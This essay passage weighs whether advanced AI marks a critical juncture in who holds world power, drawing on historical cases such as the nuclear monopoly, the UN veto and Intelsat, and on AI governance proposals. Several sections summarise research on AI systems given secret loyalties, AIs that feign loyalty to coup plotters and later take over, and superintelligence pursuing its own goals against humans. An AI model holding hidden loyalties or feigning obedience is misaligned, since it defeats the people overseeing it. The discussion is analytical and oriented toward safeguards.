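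The criticism applies to some of these studies more than others. Dell compares neighbouring districts, which removes some broad regional differences, but she has only 52 clusters of households near the boundary, and Kelly uses her article as one of his examples. Bleakley and Lin ran a test similar to Kelly's, using false portage sites further inland on the same rivers, and found no significant effect there. The criticism applies less to the airport study because it relies mainly on changes over time. The best evidence for persistence therefore comes from towns and airports, where newcomers gain by joining what already exists.

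### Two allocations of 1945

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly probably made western Europe feel safer, but it did not let the United States control Soviet behavior.

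The United States found it hard to turn the atomic bomb into dominance. It had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Stopping the Soviet bomb programme by force would have meant starting another war. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war, but President Truman's government did not try this.

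The United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself, either. It tried with Britain to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found supplies in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and their first bomb was nearly a copy of it.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations to end the US nuclear monopoly by agreement. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step of nuclear production, starting with the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all bombs first and settle inspection later, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The UN's atomic energy commission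 approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Security Council could not adopt it over Soviet opposition.

The Soviet Union was probably never close to accepting the Baruch Plan, so the plan is a poor example of a near miss that could have changed the century. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and accepting it would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make one.

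The veto that protected the Soviet Union in the UN Security Council was itself allocated in 1945, when the UN Charter gave permanent seats to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each can block any Council decision that is not procedural. Britain and France have since lost their empires, and the Soviet Union has dissolved. Germany, Japan and India all have larger economies than France but no permanent seat. The seats have changed hands only between governments that claimed the same country. Beijing took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia inherited the Soviet seat in 1991. The Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but none of the new members received a veto.

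The main difference is who could end each arrangement. The Soviet Union could end the nuclear monopoly without American permission by building a bomb, and preventing that would have taken a war or an extraordinary agreement. Abolishing the veto requires amending the Charter, which all five veto holders must approve, so any one of them can keep the veto by refusing.

The veto has also lasted because governments can work around it. In 1956, Britain and France vetoed a resolution meant to stop the fighting over the Suez Canal, which they were about to join. The United States forced them to withdraw within weeks by putting pressure on the British currency. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. If the veto had let Britain or France control other great powers, those powers would have had a much stronger reason to abandon the UN. Britain and France kept a legal right to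 block one body's decisions, but that right did not preserve the power they had in 1945.

### What carries over to AI

A rival can end a monopoly on AI model weights without the leader's consent, just as one ended the American nuclear monopoly. But an AI model, unlike a bomb, might design a better version of itself, earn money and replace officials, so a leader in AI could gain a great deal from a four-year monopoly without starting a war. The American experience shows that a lead that looks decisive can yield little, but not whether this holds when the technology itself can extend the lead.

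An international body for AI could more easily repeat the history of the UN Security Council veto. If each founder could block changes to the body's rules, the founders' privileges might last for generations. But their power over AI would depend on whether other governments and companies could ignore the body without serious consequences.

The recovery of the bombed Japanese cities suggests that destroying or seizing data centres once may not change the long-run outcome. If the same companies keep their suppliers, staff and customers, they may rebuild as those cities did. The Frankfurt hub suggests that displacement has a lasting effect only if it continues long enough for others to invest elsewhere. If export controls kept a country short of chips for years, its developers and customers might settle on other suppliers and stay with them after the controls ended.

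However, the economic studies mostly measure what happens to places, while the AI argument is about who holds power. Richmond remained a city through independence, civil war and the end of slavery, but very different people came to run it. Similarly, a region could keep its data centres for a century while their owners changed many times. Davis and Weinstein also traced Japan's regional populations back to the Stone Age, but the other studies cover a few centuries at most, and all of them compare places within a world that carried on around them. None of the studies can show how a single worldwide arrangement would behave over thousands of years.

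The best-known historical cases also make lasting change look more common than it is, because scholars tend to choose shocks that had lasting effects. Suppose that 20 of every 100 large shocks have lasting effects. If historians write about all 20 but only 8 of the other 80, 71 percent of the cases they write about will show lasting change. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but it rarely appears in lists of critical junctures because few historians credit it with changing how any country was governed.

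The studies of cities largely avoid this bias. Davis and Weinstein studied bombed cities in general instead of picking those that changed most, and Bleakley and Lin included every place where a river met the line of rapids, whether or not a town had ever prospered there. Acemoglu and Robinson, however, chose Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro because their states turned out so differently. To estimate how often a shock like AI changes the distribution of power, researchers would need to list comparable shocks before looking at their outcomes, including the many that left the same people in charge.

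## Whether different holders of power would lead to different end states

A shock can leave the same people in charge, or replace them with people who act much as they would have. The AI argument's third premise is that who holds power affects which end state the world reaches. This is true only if giving the same technology to someone else would change the long-run result.

Allocations of power can differ in how many people or organisations hold it, who they are, and what rules bind them. Giving a rival a copy of a company's model changes the number of holders. Replacing the company's chief executive changes who they are, and letting a court inspect the model changes the rules. Even if one chief executive would behave much like another, the number of companies holding power could still affect the outcome.

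### One model, four allocations

Suppose a developer has built a model that does any intellectual job as well as the best human experts and obeys whoever controls it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of such a model, if the model used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The four cases below assume the same model and the same world stock of chips, and differ only in who holds them.

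A company with the only copy would have enormous earning power but no army. No company now earns even 1 percent of world income, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. Davidson and colleagues describe how an AI company might legally outgrow its state by keeping its monopoly, growing faster than the rest of the economy, and eventually buying control of most of the country's resources. The government could seize its data centres long before that, so joint rule by company and state seems more likely than rule by the company alone. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American government puts all AI development under a council of nine. The leading company gets only three seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and its executives end up steering every major decision.

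A state with the only copy of a powerful AI system would already have soldiers, courts and the power to tax. This makes lasting dominance by one country more likely, and the rules inside that country would affect who ends up ruling. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. A president could exploit that ambiguity to stage a coup. If several firms supplied the robots and no single person could command enough of them to stage a coup, the same country might dominate the world and remain a constitutional democracy.

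With two rival states, a single world ruler becomes less likely, at least at first, while war and a lasting balance of power become more likely. Rivalry could also turn two democracies into dictatorships. A government that fears falling behind may deploy military AI before it has worked out whom the systems should obey, which makes a coup easier.

If the developer publishes the weights, thousands of organisations can run the model, but those with the most chips can run the most copies. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that vicious people will order their AI to attack first while better people hope for peace. If each holder had a 0.1 percent chance of trying this in a given year, the chance that somebody tries would be 0.2 percent with two holders and 63 percent with a thousand. Whether an attempt would succeed depends on how well the others could defend themselves.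 The post also predicts that the first holders will foresee the danger and act before the technology spreads, even at great risk, so a world of many holders might never come about.

These forecasts are speculative, but they differ enough to make it plausible that the end state depends on who holds power. They assume, however, that the AI obeys its holders, that those holders have real choices, and that they want different things.

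### AI that nobody can control

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the assumption that AI will obey whoever controls it. They expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to develop its own goals, which would conflict with human survival, and to win any fight that follows. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

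On this view, the good intentions of whoever holds power would not help, and all four allocations would lead to the same end state, in which no human holds any power. The book's companion page *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* says, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had safety manuals, which they neglected, whereas AI engineers have no such manuals.

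Even if this is right, it shows only that it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want decision-makers to prevent anyone from building one, and the allocation of power affects who those decision-makers are. A state with the only advanced project could stop it with an order. Two rivals would need a treaty that each could verify. If thousands of groups had the necessary compute, stopping them would require control over their chips. The allocation of compute and authority could therefore decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, although it could not make one safe.

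Their conclusion also depends on current techniques. If researchers learned to give an AI the goals they chose, the builder's identity would matter again, and a developer without close rivals could more easily wait for that knowledge. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to control their unreleased models support the concern, but they do not show that the problem cannot be solved.

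Who holds power may also affect whether humans stay in control of AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, then rule until those systems take over. A participant in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A reckless holder could therefore lose control to AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to happen no matter who holds power.

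### Competition that leaves no choice

People usually use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of this idea. He argued that societies may try many ways of using a technology, but under military and economic competition, those that use it badly lose wars and markets or copy their rivals to survive. Over time, the remaining societies grow more alike.

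Military competition can push different holders of power toward the same choice. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, recalls that the samurai, some of the world's most skilled swordsmen, became no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Whoever governed Japan at the time would have needed the rifles. Similarly, two governments might both prefer to keep human soldiers and test every AI system for years, but give this up because neither could trust the other to wait.

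Dafoe thought that determinism fits large scales better than small ones. This counts against the third premise, which concerns the whole world over a very long time. A president may be free to delay a weapon, but the delay may make no difference a century later.

Countries can share a technology and distribute power very differently. The United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons, steelworks and huge armies, but only one of them let voters remove its government. Competition eliminates arrangements that lose, but more than one may be good enough to survive. A determinist could answer that the Soviet system did eventually lose. But that took about seventy years, and a regime that used AI to enforce its rule might entrench itself sooner.

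The strength of competition also depends on how power is allocated. Over the past two centuries, states have generally adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several of them than when it was concentrated. A company or government with no serious rival would face little of the pressure Dafoe describes. So even if competition forced any two rivals to behave alike, a world with one holder of power could still develop very differently from a world with two.

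### Reflection and wealth

Different holders of power might come to want the same things even if they are free to choose. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could turn out well. On this view, superintelligent advisers would help the dictator work out what makes the future valuable, and the dictator would then want to bring it about.

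Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that different holders of power would reach the same end state. People with different moral views agree today on goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to their ultimate aims, which differ, and even slight differences can lead to very different outcomes over time. Holders of power also might not ask advisers to question their views. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and they want advice on how to carry it out.

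Views on this question depend on views about what morality is. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, careful reasoners might all discover them. But people might find those truths so alien that they refused to act on them, or preferred not to learn them. If there are no such truths, there is no obvious reason why different people would reach the same conclusions after reflection. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best.

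Extreme wealth might make holders of power more generous, since one person can enjoy only so much, but the evidence from today's rich is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival has.

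When values have converged in the past, it was often because one side was stronger. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a divine revelation, but it was under heavy pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. These cases support the third premise because they suggest that the values people end up with depend partly on who had power over them.

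Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future will be, but an end state is a distribution of power. A dictator and a democracy could come to share every moral belief and still govern differently, unless one of those beliefs was that the dictator should step down. Moral convergence would make the difference between the two end states matter less, but it would not remove it.

### Trade between holders

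Holders of power who disagree could also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a pleasant version of ordinary human life and a minority that wants as much happiness as the universe can support. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If trades like this were easy, a fairly wide range of starting allocations might lead to similar results.

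But people only need to trade with a view's supporters if those supporters have some power. If one person in a thousand has a particular view and chance decides who gains power, the probability that at least one holder of power shares the view is 0.1 percent with a single holder, about 10 percent with a hundred and 63 percent with a thousand. Having more holders makes a reckless attacker more likely, but for the same reason it also makes it more likely that rare and valuable ideas have a defender. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who fight for power may be especially unlikely to have some views. MacAskill also sees no reason to expect people with correct moral views to do better in a contest of force.

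Some disagreements are hard to resolve through trade. Two groups that want to devote every available resource to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover gave them resources. Even if the animal lover complies and no animal suffers, the person more willing to do harm gains resources.

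### Promises that nobody can enforce

The hope that bargaining will make the allocation of power unimportant resembles the Coase theorem in economics. If a factory's smoke harms a laundry and the two can bargain without cost, they will agree on the least wasteful solution whether the law favours the factory or the laundry. The political Coase theorem extends this to governments. Without obstacles to bargaining, people would agree on efficient policies however power was distributed among them.

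Even if the theorem held, the starting allocation would affect who got what, because a stronger party can bargain for a larger share. The same efficient policy could therefore leave power with different governments.

In a 2003 article, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Daron Acemoglu explained why the theorem often fails. A court can enforce a contract between a factory and a laundry, but no one can enforce a contract against the most powerful party in a state. A ruler who promises not to seize people's investments can break that promise while he still has the army. If he gives up the army in return for a pension, the new rulers can stop paying it. Everyone might prefer a deal to the status quo, but no one can guarantee that it will be kept.

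*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, broadly supports this reasoning. Participants reached better collective outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, including when one player had more of these than another and when using them required a transfer of political power. However, the laboratory had an experimenter to enforce the rules, and great powers have no such enforcer.

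The problem becomes severe when power shifts quickly. Suppose two governments are dividing an income of 1 unit a year, and each values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 20. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. The stronger government has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 to it. Its rival's new AI systems will reduce that chance to 40 percent within a year.

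To prevent an attack, the rival can hand over all of this year's income. From next year, it will have no reason to offer the weakened leading government more than that government could get by fighting, which is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. The rival's best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.95 × 6.4, or about 7.1, and the leading government attacks. An enforceable agreement giving each side 10 would have left both better off, since war is worth only 6.4 to the rival. If the leading government's chance of winning were going to fall to only 58 percent, the best credible offer would be worth 9.8 and peace would be possible.

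AI might provide the missing enforcement, but the two sides would have to finish verifying each other's systems before the balance of power shifted. A single company or state that already dominated everyone else would have little reason to bind itself.

### Rulers who need nobody

Rulers have kept many promises anyway because they needed people who could refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and it had to recruit and keep them. This dependence makes the third premise less important in ordinary times, because replacing a ruler changes less when the ruler can do only what millions of others will tolerate.

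Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could end this dependence in three ways. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. They could also give AI systems secret loyalties. For example, a chief executive might have each generation of AI build the same hidden loyalty into the next, including the systems an army eventually buys. Finally, a few insiders might have sole access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. These three routes could reinforce one another, since the best AI would also be the best tool for hiding a secret loyalty. A plotter might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

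Carvalho expects the effects to reach beyond coups. Elites have supported public education and other reforms partly because they needed healthy, skilled workers and soldiers. If machines did that work, elites could abandon the reforms legally and without harming themselves.

Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and the AI they describe was far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Their argument therefore establishes only that a seizure is possible, but it shows why rules could matter so much. They recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to install secret loyalties, that independent auditors check for such loyalties, and that several organisations have access to the best models. A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards, but those enforced by a second party would be harder to remove, such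 as limits on use that a developer builds into the systems it supplies to a government.

Rules can also survive because powerful people choose to keep them. A simple majority of the United States Senate could abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, but successive majorities have left it in place because they know they may be the minority after the next election. A ruler whose AI systems had removed the risk of losing power in an election would not have this reason to keep such rules.

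### The conditions for the third premise

Who holds power matters most if the AI obeys its holder, the holder faces no serious competition and doesn't need other people's cooperation, and the possible holders would still want different things after long reflection. These conditions are demanding, but a single company or state with a large lead could meet all of them. Two closely matched rivals probably could not, because each would have to respond to the other.

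The number of holders matters under weaker conditions. It affects how strong competition is, whether rare views have any bargaining power, and how many people must agree before anyone can stop a dangerous project. Some of these effects would remain even if every holder had the same character. But having more holders also makes a reckless attack more likely and a general halt harder to arrange.

Rules constrain whoever holds power only while someone else can enforce them. If a legislature waits to act until an executive commands an obedient AI army, it may still be able to pass laws but no longer have anyone to enforce them.

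## Whether people can recognise and use a juncture

A legislature can act in time only if its members notice that their chance is passing. Scholars have an easier task, because they usually start from an outcome and look back for the period that decided it. *The importance of ideas* (Hogan and Doyle, 2007) called earlier frameworks for studying critical junctures "entirely postdictive", meaning they could identify a juncture only in hindsight.

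Junctures are hard to recognise partly because a juncture is critical only in comparison with what comes after it, which people living through it have to forecast. The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome failed to forecast what would follow from Article 177.

### Signs in advance

Hogan and Doyle tried to make the concept of a critical juncture predictive. They argued that an economic crisis leads to radical new policy only if people also change their minds about how to run the economy. They tested this on crises in the United States and Sweden, but they already knew how those had turned out.

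Most of the questions Capoccia wants historians to ask about decision-makers and their options also make sense before the outcome is known. Constraints have loosened if governments or companies are doing things that law or habit would have ruled out a few years earlier. An alternative is a real option if people with authority have drafted it, budgeted for it or put it to a vote. If those people disagree about what to do, circumstances have probably not determined the decision.

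The reported dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic over their strongest models meets these tests fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence of a juncture for the international order. MacAskill, who would like several governments to build AGI together, says a joint project with China seems extremely infeasible in the current political climate.

The signs can also appear when there is no juncture. Suppose that one decade in twenty is a juncture for the world's distribution of power, and that all the signs appear in 90 percent of junctures and 20 percent of other decades. When all the signs appear, the chance of a juncture is then only about 19 percent. That may still be high enough to justify preparing for one.

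### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in steering a new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but cars are much harder to change.

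Control becomes harder partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it. AI may also become harder to control because whoever controls it could gain power over its regulators. Carmakers lobbied governments, but whoever controls AI might also be able to use it to replace the police.

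Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies. These included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. The companies that build the most advanced AI have mostly done the opposite.

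Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge says people lack. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated what monitoring it would cost or how much flexibility was worth paying for. Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so people have to predict which options they will want.

Croy answers that some effects are easier to predict than others. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of cars in general. AI is somewhere in between. Although nobody knows which institutions it will change most, it is already clear that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Publishing the weights of a very capable model therefore calls for more caution than setting a licence fee that a parliament can change next year.

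### Acting early and waiting

Winter and Bullock give two reasons in *Radical Optionality* why governments may act too late. AI advances over months, whereas earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use. Institutions have also been slow to recognise exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year, or about tenfold in ten years.

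Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more worried about governments acting too early. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent.

Ball's main example is open-weight AI. He fears a world in which OpenAI is worth $50 trillion, and compares it to South Korea, where by his rough figures 30 families own companies that account for 60 percent of the economy. If many people could build capable models, no company would have so much power over everyone else. Early rules that made open models impractical could therefore bring about the concentration of power he fears. But he accepts that open models might turn out to be terrible. Nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil,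 so he wants governments to take only small steps for now.

The Dispatch makes a similar case for waiting by comparing it to what finance calls a real option, a right to invest later without an obligation to do so. Such an option is valuable while much is uncertain but worthless once it expires, so the comparison favours waiting only if governments will still be able to act later.

Ball does support some early measures, including transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, and preparation for well-defined threats such as quantum computers that could break encryption. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate AI, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, because the reasoning models released in the meantime had impressed him.

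Ball's argument supports the fourth premise, because a bad early rule can lock in a bad order only if early arrangements persist. But if they do persist, having no rule can also lock in a bad order. While governments wait, companies build data centres, sign contracts and hire lobbyists, and a company worth $50 trillion could resist regulation far better than today's OpenAI can. His argument is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that would be hard to repeal, but a weaker reason to leave the allocation of power alone.

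### What a crisis can open

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much in calm times. The United States wants to shield its AI industry from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis, such as an AI failure that froze financial markets, could create a "narrow opening" by making inaction worse for governments than agreement. It would close again as attention moved on and old interests reasserted themselves.

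Of the three past crises studied, the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the most lasting international change. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, the Financial Stability Board replaced an existing forum, and regulators adopted new capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in these changes.

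In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response informally, and Britain later centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally apart from some clearer norms, because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

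COVID-19 did far more damage, with more than 7 million deaths by official counts, but it led to few lasting international institutions. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments argued about the origin of the virus, and many put their own vaccine supply first.

The scale of the harm therefore did not determine how much governments achieved afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. In Riedl and Roberts's terms, such crises look like activating junctures, in which people have to prepare the conditions beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and drafting treaties in advance, with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis.

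One precedent cited for drafting agreements in advance is an American-led text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A prepared text evidently helps when political opinion shifts, though no sudden crisis prompted that agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of response, and three cases are too few to show how often preparation works. An AI crisis may hurt one great power and help another, which would remove the shared interest that led governments to cooperate in 2008. Emergencies also concentrate authority in a few hands, which could help someone who wants to keep it. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to define in advance what triggers emergency powers, and courts to limit those powers. They call the whole approach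 second-best.

### Laws that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period unless people reauthorise them. Lawmakers could set the period in years or in computation. Suppose a law expires once the world has done as much computation as it would in 20 years at today's rate. If computation grew 2.6-fold a year, as Li estimates for the world's compute, that would take about three years.

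An expiry clause helps opponents of a law, because its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. But legislators may keep renewing the law, as the US Congress did with surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 before some of them lapsed in 2020. The clause also works only if courts, officials and soldiers treat an expired law as void. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19 years and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". A ruler with obedient AI systems could use them to enforce an expired law.

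MacAskill also wants to slow the intelligence explosion so that people have more time to decide. The leading country could refrain from pooling its companies' chips, since pooling them would quickly triple the compute available for the largest training runs. Countries could also agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which rivals can observe. He doubts that anyone could easily enforce limits on software, but hopes that spies would expose cheating in time for the other side to respond.

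That hope depends on how much a cheat could gain before the other side responds. If a few months were enough to gain a decisive lead, the other side might discover the cheating too late to do anything about it. A leader that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead, but nobody else can make it pause. MacAskill therefore prefers that several companies or democratic countries share the lead, so that each can check the others.

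### The Intelsat precedent

At least one dominant country has given up control roughly on schedule. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the United States did so in Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Interim agreements in 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. These took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent, and began moving management away from an American company.

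The United States kept its promise in favourable conditions. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, so it was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might refuse such a trade if its dominance in AI were growing. They leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

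MacAskill drafted a treaty on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and eight other founding members would together hold 15 percent. Countries that keep the rules would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Amending or enforcing the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any change that reduced its power.

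The United States might even be able to amend the treaty alone. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, which guards against this, but his treaty text omits that condition.

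The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, and the draft has no provision for what happens if they fail. If progress is as fast as MacAskill thinks possible, power could shift long before that deadline. He therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the project's compute would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

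These safeguards give the weaker members something to withhold. But a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, so a government that seized the right data centre might get a usable copy. The Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, but this would give them leverage only while the United States needed it.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* recommends that companies with shareholders from many countries build AGI, an approach that may be more practical if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would depend on each company's home government to respect their property rights, even after AGI had made that government much stronger.

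### Now or next year

Suppose a government must choose between two rules, one that spreads compute among many companies and one that concentrates it under close supervision. The right rule is worth 100, the wrong rule is worth −50 because it locks in a bad arrangement, and having no rule is worth 0. Officials have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly today and 90 percent after a year of study. A permanent rule adopted today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average. One adopted next year is worth 85, if the government can still make the choice then.

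The government could also adopt its best guess today and review it next year at a cost of 10. This option is worth 75 if the window stays open and 40 if it closes.

| Chance that the window closes within the year | Permanent rule now | Rule now, review next year | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| 20% | 40 | 68 | 68 |
| 40% | 40 | 61 | 51 |
| 60% | 40 | 54 | 34 |
| 80% | 40 | 47 | 17 |

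Waiting is better than a permanent rule unless the chance of closure exceeds 53 percent. Ball's concern about lock-in accounts for much of that threshold, which would fall to 33 percent if the wrong rule were useless rather than harmful. The threshold also depends on how much officials would learn by waiting. If a year of study raised their chance of choosing correctly only to 70 percent, the threshold would fall from 53 to 27 percent.

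A rule with a review is better than waiting once the chance of closure exceeds 20 percent. If the chance is 20 percent every year, the window will stay open for another four and a half years on average. But the review is worthwhile only if the government can still change the rule next year. If the companies that gained from the first rule could ignore the review, the rule would be permanent in practice, and waiting would be better whenever the chance of closure was below 53 percent.
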